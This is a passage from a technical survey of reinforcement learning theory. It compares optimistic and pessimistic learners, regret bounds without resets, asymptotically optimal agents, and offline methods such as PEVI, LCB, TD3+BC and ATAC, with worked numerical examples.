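| Hopper | 3,390 | 2,896 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,786 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 4,761 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,349 | 5,003 | 5,899 |

TOP's advantage over TD3 comes partly from predicting the whole range of rewards, so the fairer comparison is with distributional TD3, which TOP beats by 9 to 18% on these tasks. When Moskovitz and colleagues fixed β for the whole of training, β = 0 scored higher on HalfCheetah and β = −1 scored higher on Hopper. TOP matched the better setting on both. During training, the bandit's choices became more optimistic on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. On Ant they became more pessimistic until about halfway, then more optimistic. Since β affects both what the agent tries and how it learns from the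 results, these scores can't show how much of the benefit came from better exploration.

### Resets and ways back

In all these experiments, a robot that falls over starts again. UCBVI's guarantee also relies on restarts. A new episode begins every H steps whatever the agent has done, so no mistake can reduce the total reward by more than H.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduces UCRL2, an algorithm that learns in a single run without resets. It considers every environment that is statistically plausible given the data, picks the one that allows the highest average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recalculates the policy whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. Its regret is of order DS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. D is the *diameter* of the environment, which is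 the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest.

The diameter matters because an exploring agent may end up in a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to get back. The number of steps needed to guarantee a given average loss per step grows like D². If the environment has even one state the agent can't leave, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds on regret against an optimal policy.

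Ma and Lee's guarantee requires neither resets nor a finite diameter because it uses a different measure of success, comparing the agent with the best policy *from the agent's current state*. Plaut and colleagues point out that, under this kind of measure, an agent that has ruined its prospects counts as successful because it can no longer do any better.

### Heaven or Hell

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why some such assumption is unavoidable. Its two actions are untried and irreversible. Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step, and Hell gives 0.

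The problem has two versions, which differ only in whether the left-hand or right-hand action leads to Heaven. The agent has no information about which version it faces when it chooses, so it takes the left-hand action with the same probability *p* in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if Heaven is on the left and pT if it is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the agent learns which action was right only after making a choice it cannot undo.

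Optimism and pessimism treat the two actions alike, but they differ once a safe action is added. Suppose the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, or go through a door that leads permanently to either Heaven or Hell. The optimistic agent goes through and loses 0.5 per step forever if it finds Hell, while the pessimistic agent stays and loses just as much if the door led to Heaven. Waiting doesn't help either, because over T steps, an agent that goes through after τ steps loses 0.5τ if the door leads to Heaven and 0.5(T − τ) if it leads to Hell. These losses sum to T/2, so one of them is at least T/4 whatever τ is.

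An agent could do better if it knew something about the door in advance or could ask a mentor who did. Without such help, no bonus or penalty can guarantee a small average loss.

### Agents that try everything

A weaker requirement is that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this is dangerous. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including ones that never reset and ones that change over time. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap shrinks to zero on average over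 time.

The theorem's only assumption about the true environment is that no course of action leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". Under that assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become *inaccessible*, meaning that there is no longer a recognisable, recurring situation in which some fixed plan would have at least some fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer do itself serious harm.

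The proof depends on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the agent has carried out some plan 100 times, always with poor results, and never does so again. Another possible environment would have behaved identically so far, but in it the 101st attempt leads to maximal reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too. It can't tell the two environments apart without trying the plan again, and by the No Heaven assumption its present prospects fall short of what another attempt might bring. So it must try again, and the same argument applies after every failure. The agent therefore carries out every computable plan infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving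 10,000.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it covers only dangers that recur in a fixed share of time steps. One such agent, which uses Thompson sampling, never entirely rules out the true environment, so it keeps drawing that environment and acting on it, but it also keeps testing others that might yield more reward. UCB1 does something similar on a smaller scale. Because ln t grows without limit, it returns to every arm infinitely often, which is harmless when a bad pull loses at most 1 unit of reward.

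The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it depends on the requirement that the agent succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to try. An agent can avoid this result by ruling out some possibilities or by accepting that it may never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

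An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next step counts for a tenth of the total value. Trying the second action once at the start, and returning to the first if it fails, has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and it fails, the probability that it will ever give a reward of 1 is only 1/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent stays with the first action. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because the second action may later start giving 1 without the agent finding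 out. However, the same comparison of expected rewards can also lead an agent to decline an action that might destroy it.

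## Pessimism with recorded data, and whether it is optimal

A learner that has only recorded data takes no actions while it learns, so it can't enter a trap, but it also can't test a promising estimate. By the earlier inequality, subtracting the confidence width limits its loss to twice the widths along the optimal policy's path. This is fairly easy to turn into an algorithm. It is harder to determine whether another rule could do better, and two well-known answers seem to contradict each other.

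### Pessimistic value iteration, line by line

Jin and colleagues call their algorithm PEVI, for pessimistic value iteration. It takes a set of recorded episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, and gives everything after the last step a value of zero. Then, starting at the last step, it repeats these operations:

1. For each state and action, use the records to estimate the reward plus the average value of the next state.
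2. Subtract a penalty for uncertainty.
3. Raise any result below 0 to 0, and cut any result that exceeds the number of steps left, because the true value can't lie outside that range.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.
5. Take that result as the value of the state and move back one step.

Suppose a hospital has the records of 404 patients who each had a two-step treatment, with a reward of 1 for recovery at the end. Of the 400 patients on course A, 240 recovered, and of the 4 on course B, 3 recovered. Let the penalty at each step be 1/√n, where n is the number of patients on the course. At the second step, A is worth 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and B is worth 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. At the first step, PEVI subtracts the penalty again, which leaves 0.50 for A and −0.25 for B, and it raises B's value to 0. It recommends A, whereas a greedy learner would recommend B. Even if all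 four patients on B had recovered, B would be worth only 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If A is the better course, PEVI is guaranteed to lose at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.20. If B is better, the bound is 2.00, which guarantees nothing because the whole reward is only 1.

The guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step simultaneously. The rewards and next states in the records must also come from the environment where the learner's policy will operate. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the actions in any way, and the records needn't include every state and action.

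Counting trials works only if the same states keep coming up. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues assume that d known numbers, the *features* φ, describe each state and action, and that the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear in φ. PEVI then estimates values by a form of linear regression, and its penalty is

β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the records for that step.

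I is the identity matrix, and β is of order dH up to a logarithmic factor. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is β/√(n + 1), which is close to the usual 1/√n width.

The formula also gives sensible penalties to actions that nobody has tried. Suppose there are 99 records with features (1, 0) and 3 with features (0, 1). Λ then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and the penalties for these two actions are 0.10β and 0.50β. An untried action with features (½, ½), whose results are an even mix of the other two, gets a penalty of about 0.25β. An action with only a third feature, which appears in no record, would get the full β.

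β is so large partly because PEVI uses the same records at every step. Its estimate of the next state's value depends on the same data as the regression that uses it, so the penalty has to allow for every value function the algorithm might have produced. Jin and colleagues show that β can be of order √d·H if the learner splits the records into H parts and uses a different part for each step, although each regression then has less data.

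A learner can also shrink the penalty by basing it on an estimated variance, as Azar and colleagues do for their refined bonus in online learning. In problems with few enough states to count, Yin and colleagues describe a penalty of order √(V/n) + H/n, where V is the estimated variance of the reward plus the next state's value. With H = 10 steps and n = 10,000 trials, the simpler H/√n penalty is 0.1, ignoring constants. If the environment is deterministic, V is zero and the variance-based penalty is 0.001.

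### What the minimax result establishes

Let U be the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal policy's path. PEVI loses at most 2βU. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the loss divided by U averages at least some fixed constant. So no algorithm can guarantee a loss much smaller than U on every problem, and PEVI comes within a factor of about β of this limit. PEVI is *minimax optimal* in this sense, meaning that its worst case is about as good as any other algorithm's.

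The result doesn't show that PEVI is the best choice for a particular dataset. It also measures loss relative to U, which depends only on the data about the optimal policy.

### Penalties with neural networks

Neural networks have no exact counterpart of Λ, so deep learning methods use rougher penalties. MOPO and MOReL both train a model of the environment on the records, then learn a policy inside that model. MOPO subtracts from each of the model's rewards an estimate of how unreliable the model is at that point. MOReL treats poorly covered states and actions as leading to a dead end with a very low reward. CQL (conservative Q-learning) uses no model. While training the network that estimates values, it lowers the estimates for actions in general and raises those for recorded actions, so unrecorded actions end up with relatively low estimates. PEVI's guarantee requires the penalty to be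 at least as large as the error, which is hard to ensure in any of these three methods.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that, in earlier experiments, model-based methods did better on randomly collected data, while methods that keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy did better on data from near-experts. Someone with a new dataset often doesn't know which kind it is, so they ask whether a single algorithm can do as well as possible on both.

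### The coverage coefficient C*

They describe a dataset by one number, C*. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, of the optimal policy's share of visits to the data's share. If an expert produced the records, C* is 1. In a bandit, C* is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the pulls. In the earlier table, A had 400 of the 429 pulls, B had 25 and C had 4. The learner doesn't know which arm is best, so it can't tell whether C* is about 1.07 (if A is best), 17 (if B is) or 107 (if C is).

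With N records, the best arm has about N/C* trials, so its confidence width is about √(C*/N). The lower-confidence-bound rule, LCB, loses at most twice that width, so its loss is of order √(C*/N), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 records and a C* of 4, √(C*/N) is 0.02. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C* is 2 or more, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. They also show that the greedy rule can do far worse, losing almost 0.3 on a problem where C* is at most 1.1, for any number of records from 500 up. If many bad arms have only a trial or two each, at least one of them is likely to have a high average by chance, and the greedy rule chooses the arm with the highest average.

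When C* is below 2, however, the learner can do better than LCB by ignoring the rewards and recommending the most played arm. The best arm is then expected to get more than half of the pulls. The rule fails only if that arm gets half or less, which becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows. If the best arm is expected to get two thirds of the pulls, so that C* is 1.5, the expected loss is at most (8/9)^(N/2). This bound is 0.003 for 100 records and 0.000008 for 200, while √(C*/N) is 0.12 and 0.09.

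LCB can't fully close this gap by using a larger penalty. As the penalty grows, differences in the number of trials outweigh differences in the means, and LCB becomes the most-played-arm rule. But to get an exponential rate, the penalty's multiplier would have to grow like a power of N, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that LCB's loss would then shrink more slowly than 1/√N when C* is 6. The most-played-arm rule has a worse problem, because if a bad arm makes up 60% of the pulls, more records make the rule more likely to recommend that arm.

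This conflict disappears once there are two or more contexts, such as different types of patient. With S contexts, LCB's loss is of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

and no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors, whatever C* is. The second term comes from contexts where the records never show the best action. With 10 contexts and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.001 for pure expert data, 0.011 when C* is 1.1 and 0.033 when C* is 2. The rate therefore passes smoothly from 1/N for expert data to 1/√N for mixed data, and LCB achieves it without knowing C*.

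Playing the majority action in each context can fail when C* is 1.25. Suppose there are 10 equally common contexts. The best action in each must then make up at least 8% of all the records, for a total of 80% across the 10 contexts. The other 20% could all be records of one bad action in a single context, where it would outnumber the best action by 20 to 8. A learner that copied the majority would always get that context wrong.

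The pattern is similar for problems with many steps, but the proof in Rashidinejad and colleagues' paper has a gap when the data are almost expert data. They conjecture that LCB is optimal in that case too.

### Every setting of the dial is minimax optimal

Xiao and colleagues prove that in a bandit with recorded data, the optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, which seems to undermine the case for pessimism.

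Their rule again picks the arm with the highest index, mean + α/√n. Suppose every arm's true mean lies within β/√n of its observed mean, and α is anywhere between −β and β. The chosen arm's index is at least as high as the best arm's, so the learner's loss is at most the estimation errors of those two arms plus the two adjustments. Each of these four terms is at most β/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried arm, so the loss is at most 4β/√n_min for every such α. Since no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of 1/√n_min, the sign of α makes no difference to the worst case.

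Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each arm and let any arm be the best one. If one arm has a million trials and another has one, the barely tried arm might be much better or much worse. No rule can protect against both, so all rules have equally weak guarantees. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead limit how small the best arm's share of the records can be. Under that restriction, the greedy rule can fail badly while LCB does well. The case for pessimism therefore depends on assuming that the records cover good actions, and worst-case reasoning alone is not enough to make it.

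Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can come close to the best possible performance on every individual problem, a standard that good online bandit algorithms meet. Suppose two arms have 100 trials each, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and arm 1 is better by 0.3. The greedy rule picks the wrong arm 1.7% of the time. A rule biased towards arm 1, which picks arm 2 only if its observed mean is higher by more than 0.2, is wrong only 0.02% of the time, and its worst-case loss is still of order 1/√n. But if arm 2 is better by 0.3, the biased rule is wrong 24% of the time. When arm 1 is better, the greedy rule makes about 80 times as many mistakes as the biased one, and about 1,400 times as many with 400 trials of each arm and half the bias. This ratio increases without limit as the data grow, and a rule biased towards arm 2 would have the same advantage when arm 2 is better.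 An online learner can find out which arm is better by pulling both again.

Optimism suits records that cover the bad arms well. Suppose 1,000 patients had an old treatment and half recovered, while 4 had a new treatment and 3 recovered. The new treatment actually cures 80% of patients. With a width of 1/√n, the lower bounds are 0.47 for the old treatment and 0.25 for the new one, so LCB picks the old treatment and loses an average of 0.3 recoveries per patient. The upper bounds are 0.53 and 1.25, so the optimistic rule, UCB, picks the new treatment. It would do so even if only one of the four patients had recovered.

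In Xiao and colleagues' simulations with 100 arms, UCB did best when the behaviour policy rarely pulled the best arm and pulled the others equally often, and also when it neglected all of the ten best arms. LCB did best when the policy concentrated on one arm and spread its remaining pulls over the others, even if the favoured arm was only the tenth-best.

### Two arguments for pessimism

After showing that no rule is best on every problem, Xiao and colleagues ask how often each one is best. Suppose there are k arms, m of them have practically unlimited data, and the others have one trial each. LCB's bound on its loss is the gap between the best arm overall and the best of the well-sampled arms. UCB does well only if every arm worse than some good arm is well sampled. LCB has the better bound for every choice of the m well-sampled arms except the m worst. If all choices are equally likely,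 LCB therefore has the better bound with probability at least 1 − 1/k. With ten arms and five of them well sampled, only 1 of the 252 possible choices favours UCB.

This argument compares upper bounds, and an algorithm can do much better than its bound, so Xiao and colleagues checked it by simulation. They first used two arms, one with more trials than the other, and varied the difference between the true means from −1 to 1. LCB and UCB each did best on half of the problems. For larger numbers of arms, they spread the means roughly evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave 100 trials to each arm in a randomly chosen half or quarter of the arms. They tested up to 10,000 problems for each number of arms, and the share on which LCB did best quickly approached 1 as the number of arms grew.

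The assumption that the well-sampled arms are a random selection is harder to defend, because records usually cover actions that people chose for a reason. If they tended to choose good actions, the case for LCB is stronger than the simulations suggest. It is weaker if they avoided the best action because it was new or expensive, as with the treatments above.

The other argument uses a standard that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the learner has been told which arm is best. This difficulty is of order 1/√n when the best arm has n trials. By this *weighted minimax* criterion, LCB's worst ratio is at most of order √(log N) for N trials in total, while the ratios for UCB and the greedy rule can grow much faster. Suppose the better arm has a million trials, the other has one,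 and the gap between them is 0.1. UCB picks the worse arm at least half the time, so it loses at least 0.05 on average, although the difficulty is only about 0.001. More data on the better arm would make the ratio worse.

The criterion is close to the one that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, because 1/√n for the best arm is about √(C*/N). It also allows LCB larger losses in exactly the cases where optimism does better. With only four patients on the new treatment, the difficulty is about 0.5, so a loss of 0.3 doesn't count as a failure. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as showing that pessimism works well when the data contain enough information to predict the value of the best choice. Someone who cares about missing a better treatment has no particular reason to adopt this criterion.

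### What was settled by late 2026

Much of the theory is complete for problems with few enough states to count. Chen and colleagues write that researchers have only very recently settled the minimax limits on how much data is needed, for several major models but not all. Algorithms that first estimate the environment's probabilities and then plan, as PEVI does in such problems, can reach these limits offline even when data are very scarce. Many classical methods that learn values directly, including standard forms of Q-learning, need more data than necessary in some cases. It is still unknown whether any such method can always match the limits while keeping its lower memory use.

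Whether pessimism is needed depends on what the records cover. If they include every reachable state and action often enough, plain estimation without a penalty achieves the optimal rate, according to Yin and colleagues. That rate is √(H³/(n·d)) for n episodes, where d is the smallest share of a step's data that falls on any one reachable state-action pair. If the records cover only the optimal policy's path, the optimal rate is √(H³SC*/n) for S states, and pessimistic methods achieve it.

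Large state spaces bring other difficulties. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) discusses a method that needs no model of states. It reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy would have been to produce it than the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, the weight of a single episode can be 2²⁰, about a million, so the method needs an enormous number of records even if there is only one state. Working backwards step by step avoids this, but the usual guarantees require that the learner's functions can represent both the correct values and the result of each backward step, starting from any function the learner might have at that point. Steier lists offline learning when such assumptions fail as an open problem, because nobody has worked out precisely how the resulting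 errors combine with poor coverage.

A penalty based on the amount of data also gives no protection when the records mix several environments. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) constructs two environments with the same three actions. In the combined records, two actions always give a reward of 1 and the third always gives 0, because the records include each of the first two only from the environment where it gives that reward. A policy that uses those two actions averages a reward of 0 across both environments, while always taking the third would average 0.5. More records of the same kind would shrink the confidence widths without correcting the mistake.

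Wang and colleagues solve this by keeping track of which environment each record came from. Their learner makes a pessimistic estimate of a policy's value in each training environment and looks for the policy with the highest average estimate. One part of its loss shrinks as the number of environments grows, and the other depends on how well the records from each environment cover the policy that is best on average.

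## How pessimism defers to whoever produced the data

A pessimistic learner favours actions that appear often in the data, and the behaviour policy determined which actions those are. The learner is therefore biased towards that policy's choices, even without an explicit objective to imitate them.

### When the penalty outweighs the results

In the three-arm example, A has 400 trials, B has 25 and C has 4. With a penalty of c/√n, A loses 0.05c and B loses 0.20c, so the learner picks B over A only if B's observed mean is more than 0.15c higher. With c at 1.4, roughly the published factor for rewards between 0 and 1, B needs a lead of 0.21. The largest possible lead is 1, when every trial of B succeeded and every trial of A failed, so once c is above 1/0.15, or about 6.7, the learner picks A whatever the results were. C is ruled out at a smaller c, because it needs a lead of 0.45c over A. As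 c grows, the index rule of Xiao and colleagues becomes a rule of picking the most-played arm, which works well only when the records are close to expert data.

Choosing the most-played arm can do worse than following the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy pulled a worthless arm 40% of the time and two arms that always pay 1 for 30% of the time each. It averaged 0.6, but a learner with a very large penalty would pick the worthless arm, because it was played most, and earn 0.

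A moderate penalty gives better protection. Sentenac and colleagues compare learners with the behaviour policy itself, which they credit with the average reward from pulling each arm in proportion to its share of the records. The pessimistic learner falls short of any given arm by at most twice that arm's width, by the same argument as for the best arm. Its shortfall against the behaviour policy is therefore at most the average of these bounds, weighted by the number of trials. With c = 1, that is

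(400 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.40 + 4 × 1.00) / 429 ≈ 0.13.

C's interval is very wide, but the behaviour policy hardly ever pulled C, so C adds little to the average. The resulting bound is much tighter than the pessimistic learner's bound against the best arm. The optimistic learner picks C and could fall about 0.6 short of the behaviour policy. For K arms and N records, the pessimistic learner's bound against the behaviour policy is at most 2c√(K/N), however unevenly the records cover the arms.

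### Penalising distance directly

Other methods defer openly, by penalising the learner for departing from the recorded actions. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add such a penalty to TD3, the online algorithm described earlier. Their method, TD3+BC, includes *behaviour cloning*, which means training a policy to copy recorded actions. The policy maximises the average over the records of

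λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where Q is the estimated value, π(s) is the action the policy would take in state s, and a is the recorded action. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average absolute size of Q, so the balance between the two terms doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose that moving the action by one unit would raise Q by 20% of its average size. The first term then gains 0.5 per unit, and the policy settles 0.25 away from the recorded action, where the growing penalty cancels any further gain.

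On 15 sets of records from simulated robots, TD3+BC scored 979 in total, compared with 595 for pure copying and 764 for CQL. Training took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for CQL. Scores fell on some tasks when Fujimoto and Gu lowered the weight on value from 2.5 to 1, which favours copying, or raised it to 4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method as a strong baseline.

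Another common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the learner maximises expected value minus τ times this divergence, its best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

the behaviour policy's probability × e^(value/τ).

When τ is 0.1 and the values are the observed means, the learner pulls A 91% of the time instead of 93%, and B 8.5% instead of 5.8%. An arm that the behaviour policy never pulled keeps a probability of zero, whatever its estimated value. Language model training often uses the same penalty, with a starting model in place of the behaviour policy.

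These penalties don't shrink as evidence accumulates. With 10,000 times as many records and the same means, the KL learner would still pull A 91% of the time unless someone reduced τ. A learner with a c/√n penalty would switch to B, because its penalties would be a hundred times smaller. The squared penalty in TD3+BC can also fail when the records mix different habits. If half the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average penalty is smallest for driving straight into it.

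### Maximising the worst-case advantage

In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) build the comparison with the behaviour policy into the learner's objective. A policy's *advantage* is the extra reward it would earn over the behaviour policy, and their method, ATAC, looks for the policy whose advantage is largest under the least favourable explanation of the records. They call this *relative pessimism*, in contrast to *absolute pessimism*, which maximises the worst-case reward.

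Suppose a small dataset fits two explanations of how the environment works, and the learner can copy the behaviour policy, follow policy X or follow policy Y.

| Policy | Reward under explanation 1 | Reward under explanation 2 | Worst reward | Worst advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Y | 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Absolute pessimism picks X, which earns only half as much as the behaviour policy if explanation 1 is right. Relative pessimism picks Y, which is better than the behaviour policy either way.

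ATAC trains two networks against each other. For each candidate policy π, the *critic* searches for a value function f that minimises

average of [f(s, π(s)) − f(s, a)] + β × (inconsistency of f with the recorded rewards and next states).

The *actor* then adjusts the policy to make the first term as large as possible. The result is no worse than the behaviour policy, for any β of zero or more, for these reasons:

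1. A policy that copies the behaviour policy scores exactly zero under every f, because its actions and the recorded ones have the same distribution.
2. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case score, so its score is at least zero.
3. The true value function has no inconsistency, so it would have cost the critic nothing in the second term. The critic found a total at least as low, so the score can't exceed the true advantage (up to a constant factor). The true advantage is therefore at least zero too.

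The argument is valid only if the actor's set of policies includes the behaviour policy, the critic's set of functions includes the true values, and training solves both optimisation problems. With N records, its conclusion holds up to an error that shrinks like 1/√N, provided that β grows no faster than √N. ATAC can also learn a policy that does about as well as any other policy the records cover well, if β is chosen correctly, but the error in that bound shrinks only like 1/N^(1/3).

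With β at zero, ATAC ignores the rewards and only imitates the behaviour policy, so Cheng and colleagues describe imitation as the most pessimistic form of offline learning. A higher β rules out more explanations and makes the learner less pessimistic. They suggest starting at zero and raising β until performance drops, which should avoid ever deploying a policy much worse than the existing one. On one set of records from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy at every β they tried from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism beat it only within a narrow range of β.

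On varied Hopper records where the behaviour policy averaged 14.9, ATAC scored 102.5 and TD3+BC scored 31.4. However, Cheng and colleagues chose β by testing policies in the simulator, which a purely offline learner can't do. ATAC did badly on records of human demonstrations. On a pen-turning task it scored 53.1, against 207.8 for the humans, and none of the other offline methods matched the humans either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the humans' actions depended on earlier events as well as the current state, which would mean the actor's set of policies didn't include the behaviour policy.

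Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, extend relative pessimism to any baseline policy, such as a hospital's current practice when its records come from an older practice. The baseline has zero advantage over itself in every model of the environment that the learner considers, so the learned policy is never worse than the baseline, however little the records cover. Competing with the best policy that the records cover also requires the records to cover the baseline and someone to tune the degree of pessimism. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline can fail in practice if training doesn't find a sufficiently unfavourable model.

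### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps a learner close to the data, the learner might do well even when the rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. The table gives the scores for ATAC, one of the five methods, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Hopper and Walker2d can fall over, which ends the episode, but the training data for the results in the table exclude the falls.

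| Records | Behaviour policy | Copying | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium skill | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, varied behaviour | 15.0 | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, ATAC does slightly better with wrong rewards than with the true ones. The records contain nothing about what happens after a fall, so a pessimistic learner gives low values to actions that lead towards a fall. With negated rewards, ATAC's robot stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 for the behaviour policy. In these records, the robots that stayed up longer also earned more reward.

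Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the rewards it is given while staying within the recorded states and actions. If every policy that stays there is good, the rewards hardly matter. The varied Hopper records allow many ways of staying within the data, some much worse than others, so the learner needs the true rewards to tell them apart. HalfCheetah can't fall and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't indicate skill. Wrong rewards led to worse results than copying in that environment.

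Some features of the experiments make the results less surprising. Li and colleagues tuned how pessimistic ATAC was for each dataset and type of reward by testing policies on the real task, so the tuning used some information about the true rewards. Removing the falls also accounted for most of ATAC's improvement on records of random Hopper behaviour. It scored 5.6 with the true rewards and the original records, 18.8 once the falls were gone, and 22.6 when the rewards were also zero. On Walker2d, removing the falls lowered CQL's score from 81.4 to 2.1 even with the true rewards, so its 2.0 with zero rewards doesn't show that wrong rewards were the problem.

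The pattern also appeared in robot arm tasks. ATAC succeeded at inserting a peg 82% of the time with the true rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 58% for copying. But the records marked successful attempts as finished and cut off failures after 500 steps, so they contained information about the goal even without rewards.

The survival instinct could be useful for safety. In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the records of 16 simulated tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised safe-learning method on each task, though it usually earned less reward.

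Later work suggests that the effect depends on the method and the data. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports that a controller's performance deteriorated significantly only when all the reward labels were wrong, and suggests pessimism as a possible reason. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) reports that, on a braking task, reward labels of zero hurt CQL and another common method much more than a third method, possibly because errors in the first two build up from step to step.

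Researchers also use wrong rewards to check their datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a dataset as unsuitable for testing learned rewards if training on wrong rewards already gives high scores. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the score from training with zero rewards as a baseline, and notes that offline methods largely ignore rewards when all the records come from experts.

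### Why records can't replace a mentor

A pessimistic learner that stays close to the records is like someone deferring to a mentor who has left. It can study the mentor's past decisions but can't ask about a new case. In the earlier example with an old and a new treatment, the pessimistic learner stayed with the old one, which led to 0.3 fewer recoveries per patient. One answer from a doctor who knew the new treatment could have prevented this.

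Letting a learner request reward labels for recorded data helps only partly. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) divides such a learner's shortfall into a part that depends on the labels and a part that the offline data fix in advance. More labels can reduce only the first part.

Records also contain no guidance for states that nobody visited. Pessimism discourages the learner from entering those states, but once it is in one, every action has the same large penalty. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the recorded states and can't return on its own. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of leaving and spends an average of 37 steps outside the recorded states. If it could ask a mentor as soon as it left, and the answer brought it back in one step, it would average about one query and one step outside. Fujimoto and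 Gu found that policies trained offline had occasional episodes far worse than their average, unlike policies trained online. They suspect poor generalisation to unobserved states, but they didn't isolate the cause.

The people who produced the records may also have been unskilled, or a mixture of good and bad. If 90% of the records come from novices who average 0.3 and 10% from experts who average 0.9, the behaviour policy averages 0.36, and a guarantee of doing no worse ensures only 0.36. Someone with access to a live mentor could choose to ask an expert. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that copying can do poorly on mixed records, whereas offline reinforcement learning can combine the useful parts of several imperfect attempts. It needs informative rewards to do this, as the HalfCheetah results show.

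Even correct rewards may not stop a learner from repeating prejudiced decisions in its data. Li and colleagues warn that offline methods can reproduce racial or gender bias, and that relabelling the data with different rewards doesn't easily correct it, because the learner still stays close to the recorded decisions.

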